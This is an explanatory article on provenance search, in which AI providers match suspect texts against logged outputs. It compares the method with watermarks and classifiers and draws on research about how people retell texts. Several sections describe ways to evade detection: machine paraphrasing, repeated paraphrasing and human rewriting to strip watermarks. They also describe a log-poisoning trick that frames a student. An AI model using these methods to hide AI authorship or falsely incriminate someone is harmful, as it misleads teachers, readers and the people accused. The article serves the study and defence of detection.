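# Matching Ideas Rather Than Wording When Tracing a Text to AI Output

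## How a provider can search its logs for the source of a text

A provenance search looks through the texts an AI model has already produced to find the source of another text. The company that runs a chatbot (the provider) can keep a copy (a logged output) of each answer it sends to a user. Later, someone may bring the provider a text of doubtful origin (the suspect passage), such as a student's essay or a newspaper article. The provider compares it with every logged output, and if one is close enough, it becomes the candidate source.

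The search is easy when the writer copied the output word for word, and it gets harder as the writer changes more. An invented example shows how hard it can get. A user asks a chatbot for ideas for a town library, and the provider logs this answer:

> A library could lend umbrellas from boxes at bus stops. Advertising on the canopies would pay for the scheme. The council could use return rates by district to see where people have stopped trusting public services.

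Some weeks later a sentence appears in a local newspaper column:

> You could find out where a town has given up on its council by handing out free brollies and counting which come home.

Anyone who reads both texts will suspect a connection, because measuring trust in a council with umbrellas is an odd idea. Yet the texts share only six words: "a", "by", "could", "council", "on" and "where". The column also leaves out the library, the bus stops and the advertising. It is a retelling, a new account from memory or understanding, whereas a paraphrase rewords a text but tries to keep all its content. The main tests of provenance search so far have used machine-written paraphrases.

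### Search, watermark and classifier

Two other techniques aim to identify AI text without looking for its source. One is watermarking, which marks the text while the model writes it. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues tested a watermarking scheme in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). Software uses the preceding tokens (words or pieces of words) to pick a random "green" part of the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose its next token from that part. A detector that has the secret rule for picking the green part counts the green tokens in a text and flags it if there are far more than chance would give. The count requires no log and shows that a watermarked model probably wrote the text, but not which answer the text came from.

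A classifier judges the style of finished text. Some learn from examples of human and machine writing, while others measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Anyone can run one on text from any model. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) groups watermarks and log searches as "prepared" detectors, because the provider must act before the suspect text exists, and contrasts them with these after-the-fact methods.

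Style is a weak basis for detection if models come to write as people do. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the best possible detector of this kind:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

AUROC is the chance that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so ½ is no better than guessing. TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when human and AI texts follow the same distribution, to 1, when the two distributions do not overlap. As TV approaches 0, the best possible detector's AUROC falls towards ½. This argument does not apply to a provenance search, because the result depends on what is in the log, not on how human the text looks.

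Only the provider can run the search, and only for its own models. A person who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no log. Regulation doesn't ensure that a log exists either. The voluntary European code of June 2026 asks for watermarks in text of at least 200 tokens but lists logging as optional, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). The law firm Freshfields notes that the first draft had required logging "where necessary".

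### From a log to a score

Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed the standard form of the method in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023). The provider stores every output the model has produced, y₁ to y_N, and passes each one through an encoder, a program that turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector. When the encoder is a neural network, this vector is called a passage embedding. The network is trained to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.

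When a suspect passage y′ arrives, the provider encodes it in the same way and compares its vector with every vector in the log:

score = max over i = 1, …, N of (**y′** · **y**ᵢ) / (|**y′**| |**y**ᵢ|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths gives the cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, as those of a passage and its verbatim copy do, and 0 for vectors at right angles. The provider takes the highest similarity over the whole log and flags the passage if it exceeds a threshold T.

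Krishna and colleagues computed the embeddings with P-SP, a small model trained on pairs of paraphrases. It is fairly good at distinguishing rewordings from passages that only share a topic. Its similarity scores averaged 0.09 for random pairs of paragraphs from the same novel and 0.76 for different translations of the same paragraph.

They also tried BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that uses no learned representation of meaning. Each word of the suspect passage that also occurs in a logged output adds to that output's score. Rare words add more than common ones, each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, and long outputs have their scores reduced. For the umbrella column, "council" would add something to the score and the other five shared words would add almost nothing. "Brollies" would add nothing because the log has "umbrellas".

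BM25 totals have no fixed upper limit, so setting one threshold for all queries is awkward. Krishna and colleagues therefore took the output that BM25 ranked first and computed a second score from 0 to 1, the F1 overlap. This is the harmonic mean of the share of the suspect passage's words that occur in the output and the share of the output's words that occur in the passage. The umbrella column has 23 words and the logged output has 34, with six in common, so the shares are 6/23 and 6/34 and the F1 overlap is about 0.21.

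A lower T catches more heavily reworded passages but also flags more people who never used the model. To compare methods fairly, Krishna and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 1% by running human-written answers to the same prompts through each detector and setting T so that one in a hundred scored above it. They then measured how many paraphrased outputs scored above the same T. They thought even 1% was probably too high for real use. At that rate, a university that checked 50,000 essays written without the model would flag 500 of them.

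In these results, a paraphrase counted as detected if its best score passed T, even if that score came from a log entry other than its true source. The hit rate, meaning the share of derived passages whose true source the search finds, can therefore equal the detection rate but not exceed it.

### What the 2023 tests found

The paraphrases came from DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that Krishna and colleagues trained to paraphrase using multiple English translations of the same foreign novels. DIPPER rewrites whole paragraphs, and the user can set how many words it changes and how much it reorders the content. The strongest setting in the main tests changed about 60% of the words and reordered the text.

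The search caught much more paraphrased text than the other detectors of 2023. Using BM25 on a log of 3,000 outputs, it caught 97.8% of 300-token answers from GPT2-XL after the strongest paraphrasing. A watermark caught 55.8% and OpenAI's classifier caught 32.7%.

A log of 3,000 is tiny, so a second experiment used 15 million outputs from a single model, in two separate collections. As the log grew from one million entries to its full size, the share of paraphrases detected fell from 98.3% to 97.3% in the collection based on Project Gutenberg books, and from 90.0% to 80.4% in the one based on Wikipedia. Some decline is unavoidable because the score is a maximum over all entries. Each new entry gives a text the model didn't write another chance of a close match, so T has to rise to hold the false positive rate at 1%, and more paraphrases fall below it. These tests don't show how far detection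 would fall with larger logs. Krishna and colleagues estimated that five million queries a day would add almost two billion entries in a year, over a hundred times their largest experiment.

The search worked poorly on short passages. When the team cut the paraphrases to 20 tokens and searched a log of two million outputs, BM25 detected fewer than 25% of them. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The sentence about brollies has 23 words, so its length alone puts it near the bottom of that curve, regardless of how freely it departs from its source.

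The most surprising result is that the embedding mostly detected paraphrased text less well than the other encoder. The argument for the method is that paraphrasing keeps the meaning, so one would expect the embedding to do better. The table gives the detection rates that Krishna and colleagues report for the strongest paraphrasing, with a log of 9,000 outputs pooled from three models.

| Task | Model that wrote the output | BM25 | Embedding (P-SP) |
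| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long answers to questions | GPT2-XL | 95.2% | 75.4% |
| Long answers to questions | OPT-13B | 94.4% | 76.4% |
| Long answers to questions | GPT-3.5 | 96.0% | 84.6% |
| Continuing a Wikipedia article | GPT2-XL | 78.7% | 63.2% |
| Continuing a Wikipedia article | OPT-13B | 79.1% | 65.6% |
| Continuing a Wikipedia article | GPT-3.5 | 37.4% | 45.6% |

Comparing meaning does not necessarily work better than comparing words, probably because even a strong machine paraphrase keeps much of the original vocabulary. If DIPPER changes 60% of a 300-token answer, 120 tokens remain. Names and technical terms are hard to replace, and BM25 gives such words the most weight.

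The last row shows the opposite pattern, and both methods do badly there. GPT-3.5 was by far the strongest of the three models, and its training data probably covered many of the subjects. If so, its continuations would have shared names and facts with the real articles from which the human comparison texts were taken, and this overlap would have raised T. This explanation is a guess, but the case resembles real use more than the others do, because a current model asked about a subject covered in its training data will usually write something close to what an informed person would.

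### Repeated paraphrasing and newer embedding models

Sadasivan and colleagues attacked the search by running text through DIPPER repeatedly, using each paraphrase as the next input. Their log held 1,000 outputs of a small model, OPT-1.3B, and they added 1,000 human passages as a control. The search still caught almost all of the paraphrased outputs after one round, but fewer than about 60% after five.

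A failed match after repeated paraphrasing does not by itself show whether the meaning was lost or the matcher was too weak. Krishna and colleagues had set repeated paraphrasing aside because, in their view, the text drifts too far from the original. Human ratings that Sadasivan and colleagues collected support this in part. Raters gave high marks for preserved content to 70.2% of first-round paraphrases and 61.4% of fifth-round ones. But in a separate check, a language model answered questions about passages almost as well after five rounds of DIPPER (95.5% correct) as before any (97%). This suggests that a weak matcher explains at least part of the drop. If individual facts survive after whole passages stop looking similar, a method that compares facts could still find a match.

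Sadasivan and colleagues also deliberately produced false matches. A teacher who wants to incriminate a student can paste the student's own essay into the chatbot and ask for a paraphrase. The provider logs the answer, and the essay then matches it. This worked every time they tried it. A high score therefore shows that two texts are related, but not which came first.

He, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *SEFD*, applied the same maximum-cosine search with newer sentence embeddings and more recent models, including GPT-4o-mini. They collected answers to 1,300 questions from Reddit and paraphrased them with DIPPER. For all four models they tried, the paraphrases scored clearly higher than human answers to the same questions. However, each log contained only the answers to those questions, including the source of every paraphrase. He and colleagues consider the log the method's main weakness,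 since a full one takes a lot of computation to search and a partial one may lack the source. Their system combines the similarity score with an ordinary detector's score, and relies on the detector when similarity is low.

Embedding models have improved greatly since P-SP, and current ones are often large language models adapted for search. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) compared such models on 30 datasets and found that they generalise best overall. But size and architecture alone did not determine how robust a model was, and the paper recommends training models directly to give the same results when someone rewords a query. A 2026 embedding model would very probably beat P-SP on DIPPER's paraphrases. None of these experiments tests whether it would put the umbrella answer near the top of a log of billions, given only the sentence about brollies.

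### When the borrowed part is small

Writers often put a chatbot's paragraph into a longer piece of their own. A single score for the whole text is a poor way to detect this. Suppose someone copies a 300-word output, unchanged, into a 3,000-word article. The two texts share 300 words, so the F1 overlap is 2 × 300 / 3,300, or about 0.18, plus whatever common words add by chance. That is close to the 0.21 of the umbrella retelling, even though this copying is verbatim. Embeddings have a similar problem, because the article's single vector also has to represent the other 2,700 words.

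In a small test of partial borrowing, Krishna and colleagues used BM25 to search a log of two million outputs. The search detected 98.2% of paraphrases of whole outputs. The rate was 86.2% for half of an output left unchanged, 68.8% for half of an output paraphrased, and 56.1% for passages that joined paraphrased material from two outputs.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared several detectors, including a watermark and the BM25 search. The search matched or beat the watermark when DIPPER or GPT-3.5 had paraphrased a whole output. The watermark did better at low false positive rates on documents of about 1,000 tokens in which only 25% or 10% came from a logged output, in one piece or split over three places. Watermark evidence accumulates as a document gets longer, but the search improved at first and then got worse, because each further stretch of unrelated text lowered the document's overall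 similarity to the logged output.

The set-up also made the search easier, because the filler around the borrowed pieces was another answer by the same model to the same prompt and so covered the same topic as the logged output. A columnist's own paragraphs about parking and potholes would resemble the umbrella answer much less.

One remedy is to cut the suspect document into short passages and search for each one. This helps with verbatim copying but less with paraphrases, since BM25 missed most of them when passages were only 20 tokens long. It also requires more searches per document, and each one can produce a false match, so T has to rise again.

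Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested log search only on machine attacks, so their study gives no hit rate for log search on human rewriting. To test watermarks against human rewriting, they had fourteen graduate students rewrite watermarked answers, with instructions to remove the watermark while keeping the length and content. The three best performers won gift certificates. The students diluted the watermark more than either machine did, but detecting it still took only about 800 tokens on average. Because the students worked with the text in front of them and had to preserve its content, they wrote paraphrases, which are closer to the source than a retelling such as the newspaper column.

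### What a single vector cannot represent

There is also a mathematical limit on what one vector per text can do. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n documents and asked how many dimensions (numbers per vector) an embedding needs if, for every possible set of k documents, some query is to rank exactly that set on top. They required the documents in the set to beat all others by a score gap of at least 2γ. Then the number of dimensions d must satisfy

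d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n. The proof is an argument about packing. Every set of k documents needs its own query vector, and the score gap forces any two of these vectors to be at least 2γ apart. One can therefore draw a ball of radius γ around each without any overlap, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many such balls. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, sets of 100 require at least 425 dimensions and sets of 1,000 require 3,296. The largest embeddings in research use have about 4,096.

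The theorem does little to limit a provenance search for a single source. In that case k = 1, and the formula requires only ten dimensions even for ten billion logged outputs. The limit begins to matter when a passage draws on several outputs and the search has to retrieve all of them. Weller and colleagues estimated the best an embedding could do with pairs by adjusting the vectors directly on the test data, which no real model can do. Extrapolating their curve to 4,096 dimensions gives a limit of about 250 million documents, beyond which some pairs cannot be retrieved, and a large provider's log could exceed that.

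The practical test is more relevant to borrowed details. Its dataset, LIMIT, contains 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes. Each query asks who likes one particular thing, and two profiles are correct. Leading embedding models struggled to place even a fifth of the correct profiles in their first 100 results, while BM25 was almost perfect. A person with a list could do the task easily, but an embedding model has to fit dozens of unrelated details into a single vector of fixed size, which *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes as an information bottleneck. A logged output with one striking idea among many ordinary ones presents the same problem.

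But BM25's success depended on exact words. In a smaller version of the test with 46 profiles, Weller and colleagues replaced the things people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", and left the queries unchanged. BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the embedding model Qwen3's fell by 38.9%, and BM25 did worse than most of the embedding models. This is the same kind of change as "umbrellas" to "brollies", and it reverses the ranking that held for DIPPER's paraphrases. The better method therefore depends on how much of the original vocabulary the writer has kept.

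A language model that reads the texts themselves is less prone to both weaknesses. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 original profiles and 1,000 queries at once, and it answered every query correctly. But no provider can have a model read billions of logged outputs for each suspect passage. The usual compromise is to search in two stages. A fast search with BM25 or embeddings first reduces the log to a shortlist, and a slower model then compares the suspect passage closely with each entry on it, a step known as reranking. Reranking can only recover a source that the first search put on the shortlist.

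## What people keep and change when they retell a text

People who retell a text don't try to keep all of its content, as they would if they were paraphrasing it. Summary, translation and adaptation also differ from retelling in what the writer tries to preserve, but some paraphrases, summaries, translations and adaptations are hard to tell from retellings.

If a student reads the umbrella answer, closes the window and writes down all three of its points in order, the result is a paraphrase, even though the student worked from memory, as a reteller does. A summary is shorter but still has to represent the whole answer, so a fair one would mention the advertising. A council officer who gives a meeting "the gist" but omits the advertising because she has forgotten it is doing something between summarising and retelling.

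A translation keeps the content and changes the language. If a columnist reads the answer in English and writes about it from memory in Welsh the next day, the column is a retelling that happens to be in another language. An adaptation changes the content on purpose, for a new setting or audience. A writer who proposes testing trust with bicycles lent at railway stations may have adapted the idea or misremembered what the library was lending, and the finished text does not show which. Because a provenance search has only that text to examine, the amount of content that survives matters more for the search than the writer's method or intentions.

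The newspaper column about brollies changes the logged answer in six ways:

| Operation | Logged answer | Newspaper column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping | The library, the bus stops, the advertising | Nothing |
| Merging | Separate sentences on lending and on return rates | One sentence covers both |
| Generalising | Lending from boxes | "Handing out", by whatever means |
| Reordering | The umbrellas first, then trust | Trust first, then the umbrellas |
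| Substituting names | "Umbrellas", "public services" | "Brollies", "its council" |
| Adding | No mention of a price | "Free" |

The column doesn't openly give an opinion, but its next sentence easily might, for instance by calling the test cheaper than another residents' survey. If advertising pays for the scheme, borrowing an umbrella probably costs nothing, so the writer may have used the word "free" because they remembered that conclusion but forgot the advertising.

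### Strange stories become ordinary

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett studied how people change a text when they retell it in his book *Remembering* (1932). In one of his methods, repeated reproduction, the same person recalls a text several times over a long period. In another, serial reproduction, each person in a chain reads the previous person's recalled version and then recalls it in turn. Bartlett introduced the chains in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering* to study how individuals' changes add up, as they do when a rumour or a folk tale spreads. He thought that such stories eventually settle into a conventional form that suits the group.

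Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that his English participants found strange and made more familiar when they retold it. In *Remembering Bartlett*, Schwartz gives two examples: canoes became rowing boats, and "something black" that came out of a dying man's mouth became foam. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) report in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* that one reteller made the ghosts a tribe called "Ghosts". Once the story had become conventional, later retellers changed it little.

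For decades nobody managed to replicate Bartlett's repeated-reproduction results. Bergman and Roediger (1999) therefore followed his procedure closely in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* They tested people on the same story after 15 minutes, a week and, for those they could reach, six months. Breithaupt and colleagues count this study among those that confirm the drift towards familiar forms.

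This drift makes a text harder to trace, because Bartlett's readers tended to replace the odd details that best identify a source. The impression that a story was odd may last longer than the details. Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, sent 21 short stories through chains of three people and found that a story's degree of surprise survived even where its facts changed. A reteller might remember that the council's test of trust was strange but forget that it used umbrellas.

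### Main points outlast details

Kintsch and van Dijk (1978), in *Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production*, tried to explain why some parts of a text last longer than others. They wrote a text out as a list of propositions, each consisting of a predicate and the things it applies to. The start of the umbrella answer would become something like (LEND, LIBRARY, UMBRELLA). In their account, a reader also forms "macropropositions", which state the main points of longer stretches of text. Three rules produce them:

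- Deletion removes a proposition that nothing later depends on, such as the position of the boxes.
- Generalisation replaces several propositions with a broader one, so that lending umbrellas, drills and tents becomes lending equipment.
- Construction replaces several propositions with the larger fact they normally make up. Lending umbrellas, counting returns and comparing districts becomes testing trust in the council.

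The reader can apply the rules again to their own results, until a single macroproposition remains that is in effect a title.

The reader's purpose determines which points count as main ones. Kintsch and van Dijk give the example of someone who reads the *Decameron* to learn about the role of women in fourteenth-century Italy and pays little attention to the plots. Similarly, a local politics columnist would keep the test of trust from the umbrella answer, while someone who sells advertising space might keep only the canopies. The two retellings would have almost nothing in common.

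The model also gives probabilities. A reader takes in a few propositions at a time and keeps some of them in mind to connect with what comes next. Each pass gives a proposition another chance, p, of appearing in later recall, so after k passes its overall chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1, this comes to 10% for a detail that the reader processes once and 41% for a proposition that stays in mind for five passes. Main points follow the same formula with a separate probability, m.

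To estimate these numbers, Kintsch and van Dijk had 87 students read a 1,300-word research report on whether the police were giving some students traffic tickets because of the Black Panther stickers on their cars. One group wrote down what they remembered immediately, another after a month, and a third after three months. For the report's first paragraph, p was 0.099 in immediate recall and 0.018 after three months, while m fell only from 0.391 to 0.321. On a single pass, a main point was about four times as likely as a detail to be recalled immediately, and about eighteen times as likely after three months.

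The later accounts were almost as long, but more of the content came from the students themselves. The share of propositions that matched the report fell from 72% to 48%. Reconstructions, which are plausible details inferred from what a person still remembers, almost doubled. For example, someone who remembers only that Peter went to Paris by train may add that he bought a ticket at the station. Errors were at most about 1% of the statements. Kintsch and van Dijk warn that the 72% and 48% are upper limits, since some matching statements were probably reconstructions that happened to be right. A provenance search has the same problem, because a claim that matches the log may be one any sensible writer would have added.

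Another thirty students read only the first paragraph and recalled it immediately. This time 87% of what they wrote came from the text, and main points had no advantage over details (0.30 against 0.33). Someone who repeats a short chatbot answer the same afternoon might therefore keep details that they would lose from a long answer repeated months later. But all these estimates rest on one paragraph of one report, and the model fitted immediate recall of the full report poorly.

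### Recall as a tree of key points

*Random Tree Model of Meaningful Memory* (Zhong, Can and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler model that predicts how much people recall from stories of different lengths. The paper measures length in clauses, the shortest pieces of text that carry meaning, such as "she passed out". The model assumes that a reader stores N of the story's clauses as a tree. The root stands for the whole story, the branches just below it for the main points, and lower branches for finer ones.

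A random process builds the tree:

1. Place three dividers at random among the N clauses. This cuts the story into up to K = 4 consecutive pieces. There are fewer when dividers fall side by side or at an end, because some pieces are then empty.
2. Cut each piece in the same way, and repeat.
3. Stop cutting a piece when it contains a single clause or when a cut leaves it whole.

To recall the story, the person starts at the root and follows every branch down until it ends or reaches level D = 4. Each piece where they stop produces one clause of recall, whether it contains one clause of the story or a dozen. The root is level 1, so reaching level 4 takes three rounds of cutting, and the model allows at most 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 recalled clauses, however long the story is. Zhong and colleagues set both K and D to four because people can hold about four items in working memory, the store for what a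 person has in mind at one moment. They did not fit either value to their data.

The trees vary at random, to represent differences between stories and between readers, but each tree leads to exactly one recall. Averaging over all possible trees gives a formula for the expected number of recalled clauses:

R(N) = 64 × Σ (−1)ᵐ⁺¹ C(N, m) / Z(m)³, summed over m = 1, …, N

C(N, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from N, and Z(m) = C(m + 3, 3) is the number of ways to place three dividers among m clauses. The formula ignores the rule that a piece stops splitting when a cut leaves it whole, but Zhong and colleagues found that this makes little difference. It gives about 8 recalled clauses for 10 stored clauses, 30 for 97, and 52 for 1,000, so each recalled clause covers on average 1.3, 3.3 and 19 clauses of the story, respectively. This implies that people write more when they recall longer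 stories, but mainly that they summarise more in each sentence.

The team tested this with 11 stories of 19 to 194 clauses. Most were people's spoken accounts of events in their own lives, or versions of such accounts written by GPT-4. For each story, 100 people recruited online watched the text scroll past and then wrote down as much of it as they could. GPT-4 divided what they wrote into clauses and matched each one to the clauses of the original that it covered. On average, a person's recall covered about half of the original. Earlier recognition tests had suggested that people retain about 70%, so they seem to remember some clauses that they never mention.

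Both the average length of recall and the spread in how much each clause covered were close to the predictions. Longer stories led to more compression, as the model requires. However, Zhong and colleagues had no independent measure of N, which weakens the test. They set N to the number of original clauses that a person's recall covered, so GPT-4's mapping supplied both the model's input and the data used to check its predictions.

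In the longest story, a mother describes in 194 clauses how her daughter died in hospital after an operation. One participant compressed this into 21 clauses, which GPT-4 matched to 85 different clauses of the original. A single sentence about relatives arriving to find the mother in hysterics covers 21 of those 85. Another, "It led to more health complications for family members", covers 13, including the father's heart attack, the son's heart attack and a sister's lasting leg pain. These 13 clauses come from several separate places in the story, which the model does not allow for because every piece of its tree is a continuous stretch. Zhong and colleagues accept that real memory must depart from a strict tree, for instance through causal links between distant points, but think this has little effect on the averages.

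GPT-4 also wrongly linked "The news was devastating", the twentieth clause of the recall in this example, to the twentieth clause of the story, in which nurses put the daughter back to bed. Such errors were rare, affecting about 1% of the mapped clauses for this story. Disagreement over abstract clauses was a bigger problem. In spot checks, people largely agreed on which parts of a story a concrete clause referred to, but could differ substantially on clauses that summarised a lot. When the team repeated the mapping with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, most mappings were identical to GPT-4's, but the two models hardly agreed on the most condensed clauses. The overall statistics stayed similar, which is enough for a theory of memory. But a provenance search has to decide about one passage, and there may be no agreed answer about what an abstract sentence corresponds to.

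### How machines retell

The main tests of log search used paraphrases written by software, and software changes a text differently from a person retelling it. Breithaupt and colleagues compared the two directly, using 116 stories of roughly 120 to 160 words. Participants read a story, then retold it in their own words on a new page for another person to pass on. Each story went through three retellings, and 348 people took part. The researchers gave an early version of ChatGPT the same starting stories and instructions, using a different account for each retelling.

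The team measured change by counting concepts with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. At each step, about 55–60% of the concepts in a human retelling were new. The pattern held with broader categories, in which "fruit" can count as a match for "apple", so synonyms do not explain the change. ChatGPT condensed the story sharply in its first retelling and then changed little except the wording.

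One of the stories is about a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He wants to talk politics with the neighbours, but they make polite excuses. In all three of ChatGPT's versions, he is still alone, wants to discuss politics and looks out of the window for company. By the third human version, the neighbours are gone and the wife is caring for a sick husband and a sick grandson. She prefers the grandson because she and her husband fight about politics. Most of the people and topics survived the human chain better than the claims about them, so a method that compares claims would have trouble with this retelling too.

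Part of the contrast comes from the set-up, since ChatGPT had the story in its input while it wrote and people had to remember it. But Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found a similar difference when contributors could see the previous contributor's work and didn't have to rely on memory. People or AI agents took turns to plan, write, review and revise a story. People more often removed or transformed elements of the story, while AI agents tended to keep and elaborate them. The researchers asked everyone to make the story as creative as possible, so the task was closer to adaptation than to retelling.

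AI systems lose a lot of content when asked to pass on what matters. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay a 195-word news article through chains of 100 steps, telling it at each step to share the important parts with the next agent. Over 100 such chains, an average of 8.8 of the 26 facts and other details they tracked (34%) reached the end, and most of the loss occurred in the first 20 steps. The city's name always survived, but quotations, hedges and attributed claims mostly disappeared within three steps.

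The final texts were about 50 words long, and Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the loss as deletion, with little new content replacing what was lost. People in Breithaupt and colleagues' chains also shortened the stories, but they kept adding new material. The difference is smaller for texts that discuss opinions. When Ghafouri and Ferrara's AI agents retold a balanced account of three views on data privacy, fewer than one of the three views survived on average, and the agents added analytical frameworks and numbered lists.

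Retellings also kept less of an argument when it shared a text with others. They kept 34% of the content of an environmental argument for denser housing when it appeared alone, but only 14% when it appeared with three other arguments. If this pattern is general, an AI summary of a long answer may drop the minor points that would have made the answer's combination of points recognisable.

As the news article lost these details, its embedding stayed fairly close to the original's, with a similarity of about 0.78. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how an unrelated article about libraries would score, but a text can evidently lose two thirds of its details and remain similar as a whole. The reverse also happens. Most facts survived Sadasivan and colleagues' repeated paraphrasing, even where the passages no longer matched. Whole-passage similarity is therefore a poor guide to how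 many individual claims have survived.

### Arguments, and longer delays

Most evidence on human retelling comes from experiments in which people read short stories and recalled them within minutes. A provenance search is more likely to involve someone who read an argument without trying to memorise it and used it weeks later for their own purposes. The students who recalled a research report after three months are the closest match, but they were also trying to reproduce what they had read.

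*Imagined versus Remembered Stories* (Sap, Smith and colleagues, 2022) provides evidence about long delays, but for retold experiences rather than texts. The study analysed nearly 7,000 short diary-like stories, including some that people wrote soon after an event and retold several months later. The later versions were shorter and mentioned fewer concrete events, but the share of the text made up of such events was not significantly smaller.

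The later versions also followed a more predictable course. Sap and colleagues measured how much easier it was for GPT-3, a language model, to predict a sentence when given the preceding sentences as well as the topic. The gain was larger for the later versions, which suggests that people had partly replaced what happened with what usually happens. Bartlett's readers did something similar with a story they had read, so the tendency may well extend to borrowed ideas.

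People may also be more likely to reorder an argument than a story when they retell it. Zhong and colleagues note that people tend to recall a story in the order they read it, which makes sense because events happen in sequence. The points of an argument often have no fixed order. The umbrella column, for example, begins with the logged answer's conclusion and works back to the umbrellas without losing anything. A matcher that relies on the order of claims could therefore do well on stories and badly on opinion columns.

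### One sentence for several claims

In the umbrella example, one sentence in the column combines three claims made in the logged answer: a library could lend umbrellas, the council could compare return rates by district, and those rates would show where people have stopped trusting public services. A human reader sees the connection at once. But a program that splits both texts into propositions and looks for pairs that make the same claim may find none, because each of the three claims contains only part of what the column's sentence expresses.

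The recall of the mother's story has 21 clauses, so a method that pairs each retold clause with one original clause can account for at most 21 of the 85 original clauses that GPT-4 found in it. The retold clauses that cover the most are also the hardest to pair. "My husband had a heart attack" is an example of "More health complications for family members", but nobody could work out the heart attack from the general statement.

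A score based on the share of the logged output's claims that reappear in the suspect passage will be low for almost any retelling, because people leave so much out. Scoring by the share of the passage's claims found in the log avoids this problem, but that score falls whenever the writer adds opinions or invents details.

One remedy is to let a retold claim match a group of source claims. Another is to compare the main points of both texts, which Kintsch and van Dijk's results suggest will last longest. But general statements fit many sources. The participant recalled the illness, but a great many stories describe illness in a family after a death. Very few describe an eighteen-year-old who complained of a pain in her leg and collapsed while saying goodbye to the other patients, and the participant left out the pain in the leg. The umbrella column is easier to trace because its main point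 is unusual.

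## Splitting a text into propositions and comparing them

To compare the claims in two texts, a program first has to turn each text into a list of claims. The usual unit is the proposition, a short statement that makes one claim and makes sense without its surrounding text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dense X Retrieval*, set three conditions:

- Each proposition expresses a distinct piece of the text's meaning, and all of them together express the whole.
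- It is minimal, so nobody could split it into further propositions.
- It is self-contained, so a reader can understand it without seeing the original text.

Sentences often make more than one claim and depend on context to be understood. "They would pay for themselves, and the council would learn something" makes two claims, and someone who reads it alone can't tell what "they" refers to. Chen and colleagues found an average of 2.3 propositions per sentence in English Wikipedia. A fixed-length chunk, such as 256 tokens, may start or stop mid-sentence and usually contains many claims. A topic such as "library services" contains no claim that someone could agree or disagree with.

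Propositions also differ from the units of multi-vector search, in which a model such as ColBERT stores one vector per token rather than one per passage. Each vector depends partly on the surrounding words, so the vector for "umbrellas" in the logged answer is influenced by the mentions of the library and the bus stops. But no single vector represents the statement that unreturned umbrellas show a loss of trust.

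Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* that the second condition has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim about each state, which can be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". A provenance search has to stop well before that, because "California exists" follows from any text about California.

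Being minimal also conflicts with being self-contained. According to *TriQua* (2026), small claims lose context that a checker may need, but keeping every modifier makes the claims large again. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, a sentence calls Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. An extractor might reduce this to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a search could match to a text about a building architect named John Miller. Similarly, "return rates would show where people have lost trust" could match an answer about library books or hire bikes if the extractor left out that the claim was about umbrellas.

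### Extraction step by step

Most current systems use a language model to extract the propositions, with written instructions for each step. The order of the steps varies. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) splits sentences first, then replaces pronouns and restores missing context, while Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, determines what a sentence means before splitting it.

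The first task is to select the statements that claim something. Claimify uses a model to check whether each sentence of a chatbot's answer contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute. If only part of a sentence does, the model rewrites the sentence to keep only that part. This suits fact-checking, the purpose of most extractors, but it could ruin a provenance search. The umbrella answer consists entirely of suggestions about what a library or council could do, and an extractor built for fact-checking might discard them all as unverifiable. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking claims in peer reviews, also filtered out speculative statements. The instructions in *VeriFact* (2025), which checks clinical text, are closer to what a provider needs because they include hypotheses as claims.

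*GRASP* (2026), a question-answering system that searches propositions, splits one sentence about the Easter Hare into four propositions: Georg Franck von Franckenau recorded the earliest evidence for it in south-west Germany in 1678, he was a professor of medicine, the hare remained unknown elsewhere in Germany until the 18th century, and another name for it is Osterhase. The original sentence mentions his profession and the name Osterhase only in passing, so a reader might not think of them as claims.

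Next, the extractor replaces pronouns and adds missing context. Claimify puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A provenance search could give the bracketed words less weight because the writer never wrote them. If a sentence has two plausible meanings and the context doesn't show which is right, Claimify drops the whole sentence. A provider would probably do better to keep both readings and search for each, because dropping the sentence may remove the only idea worth tracing.

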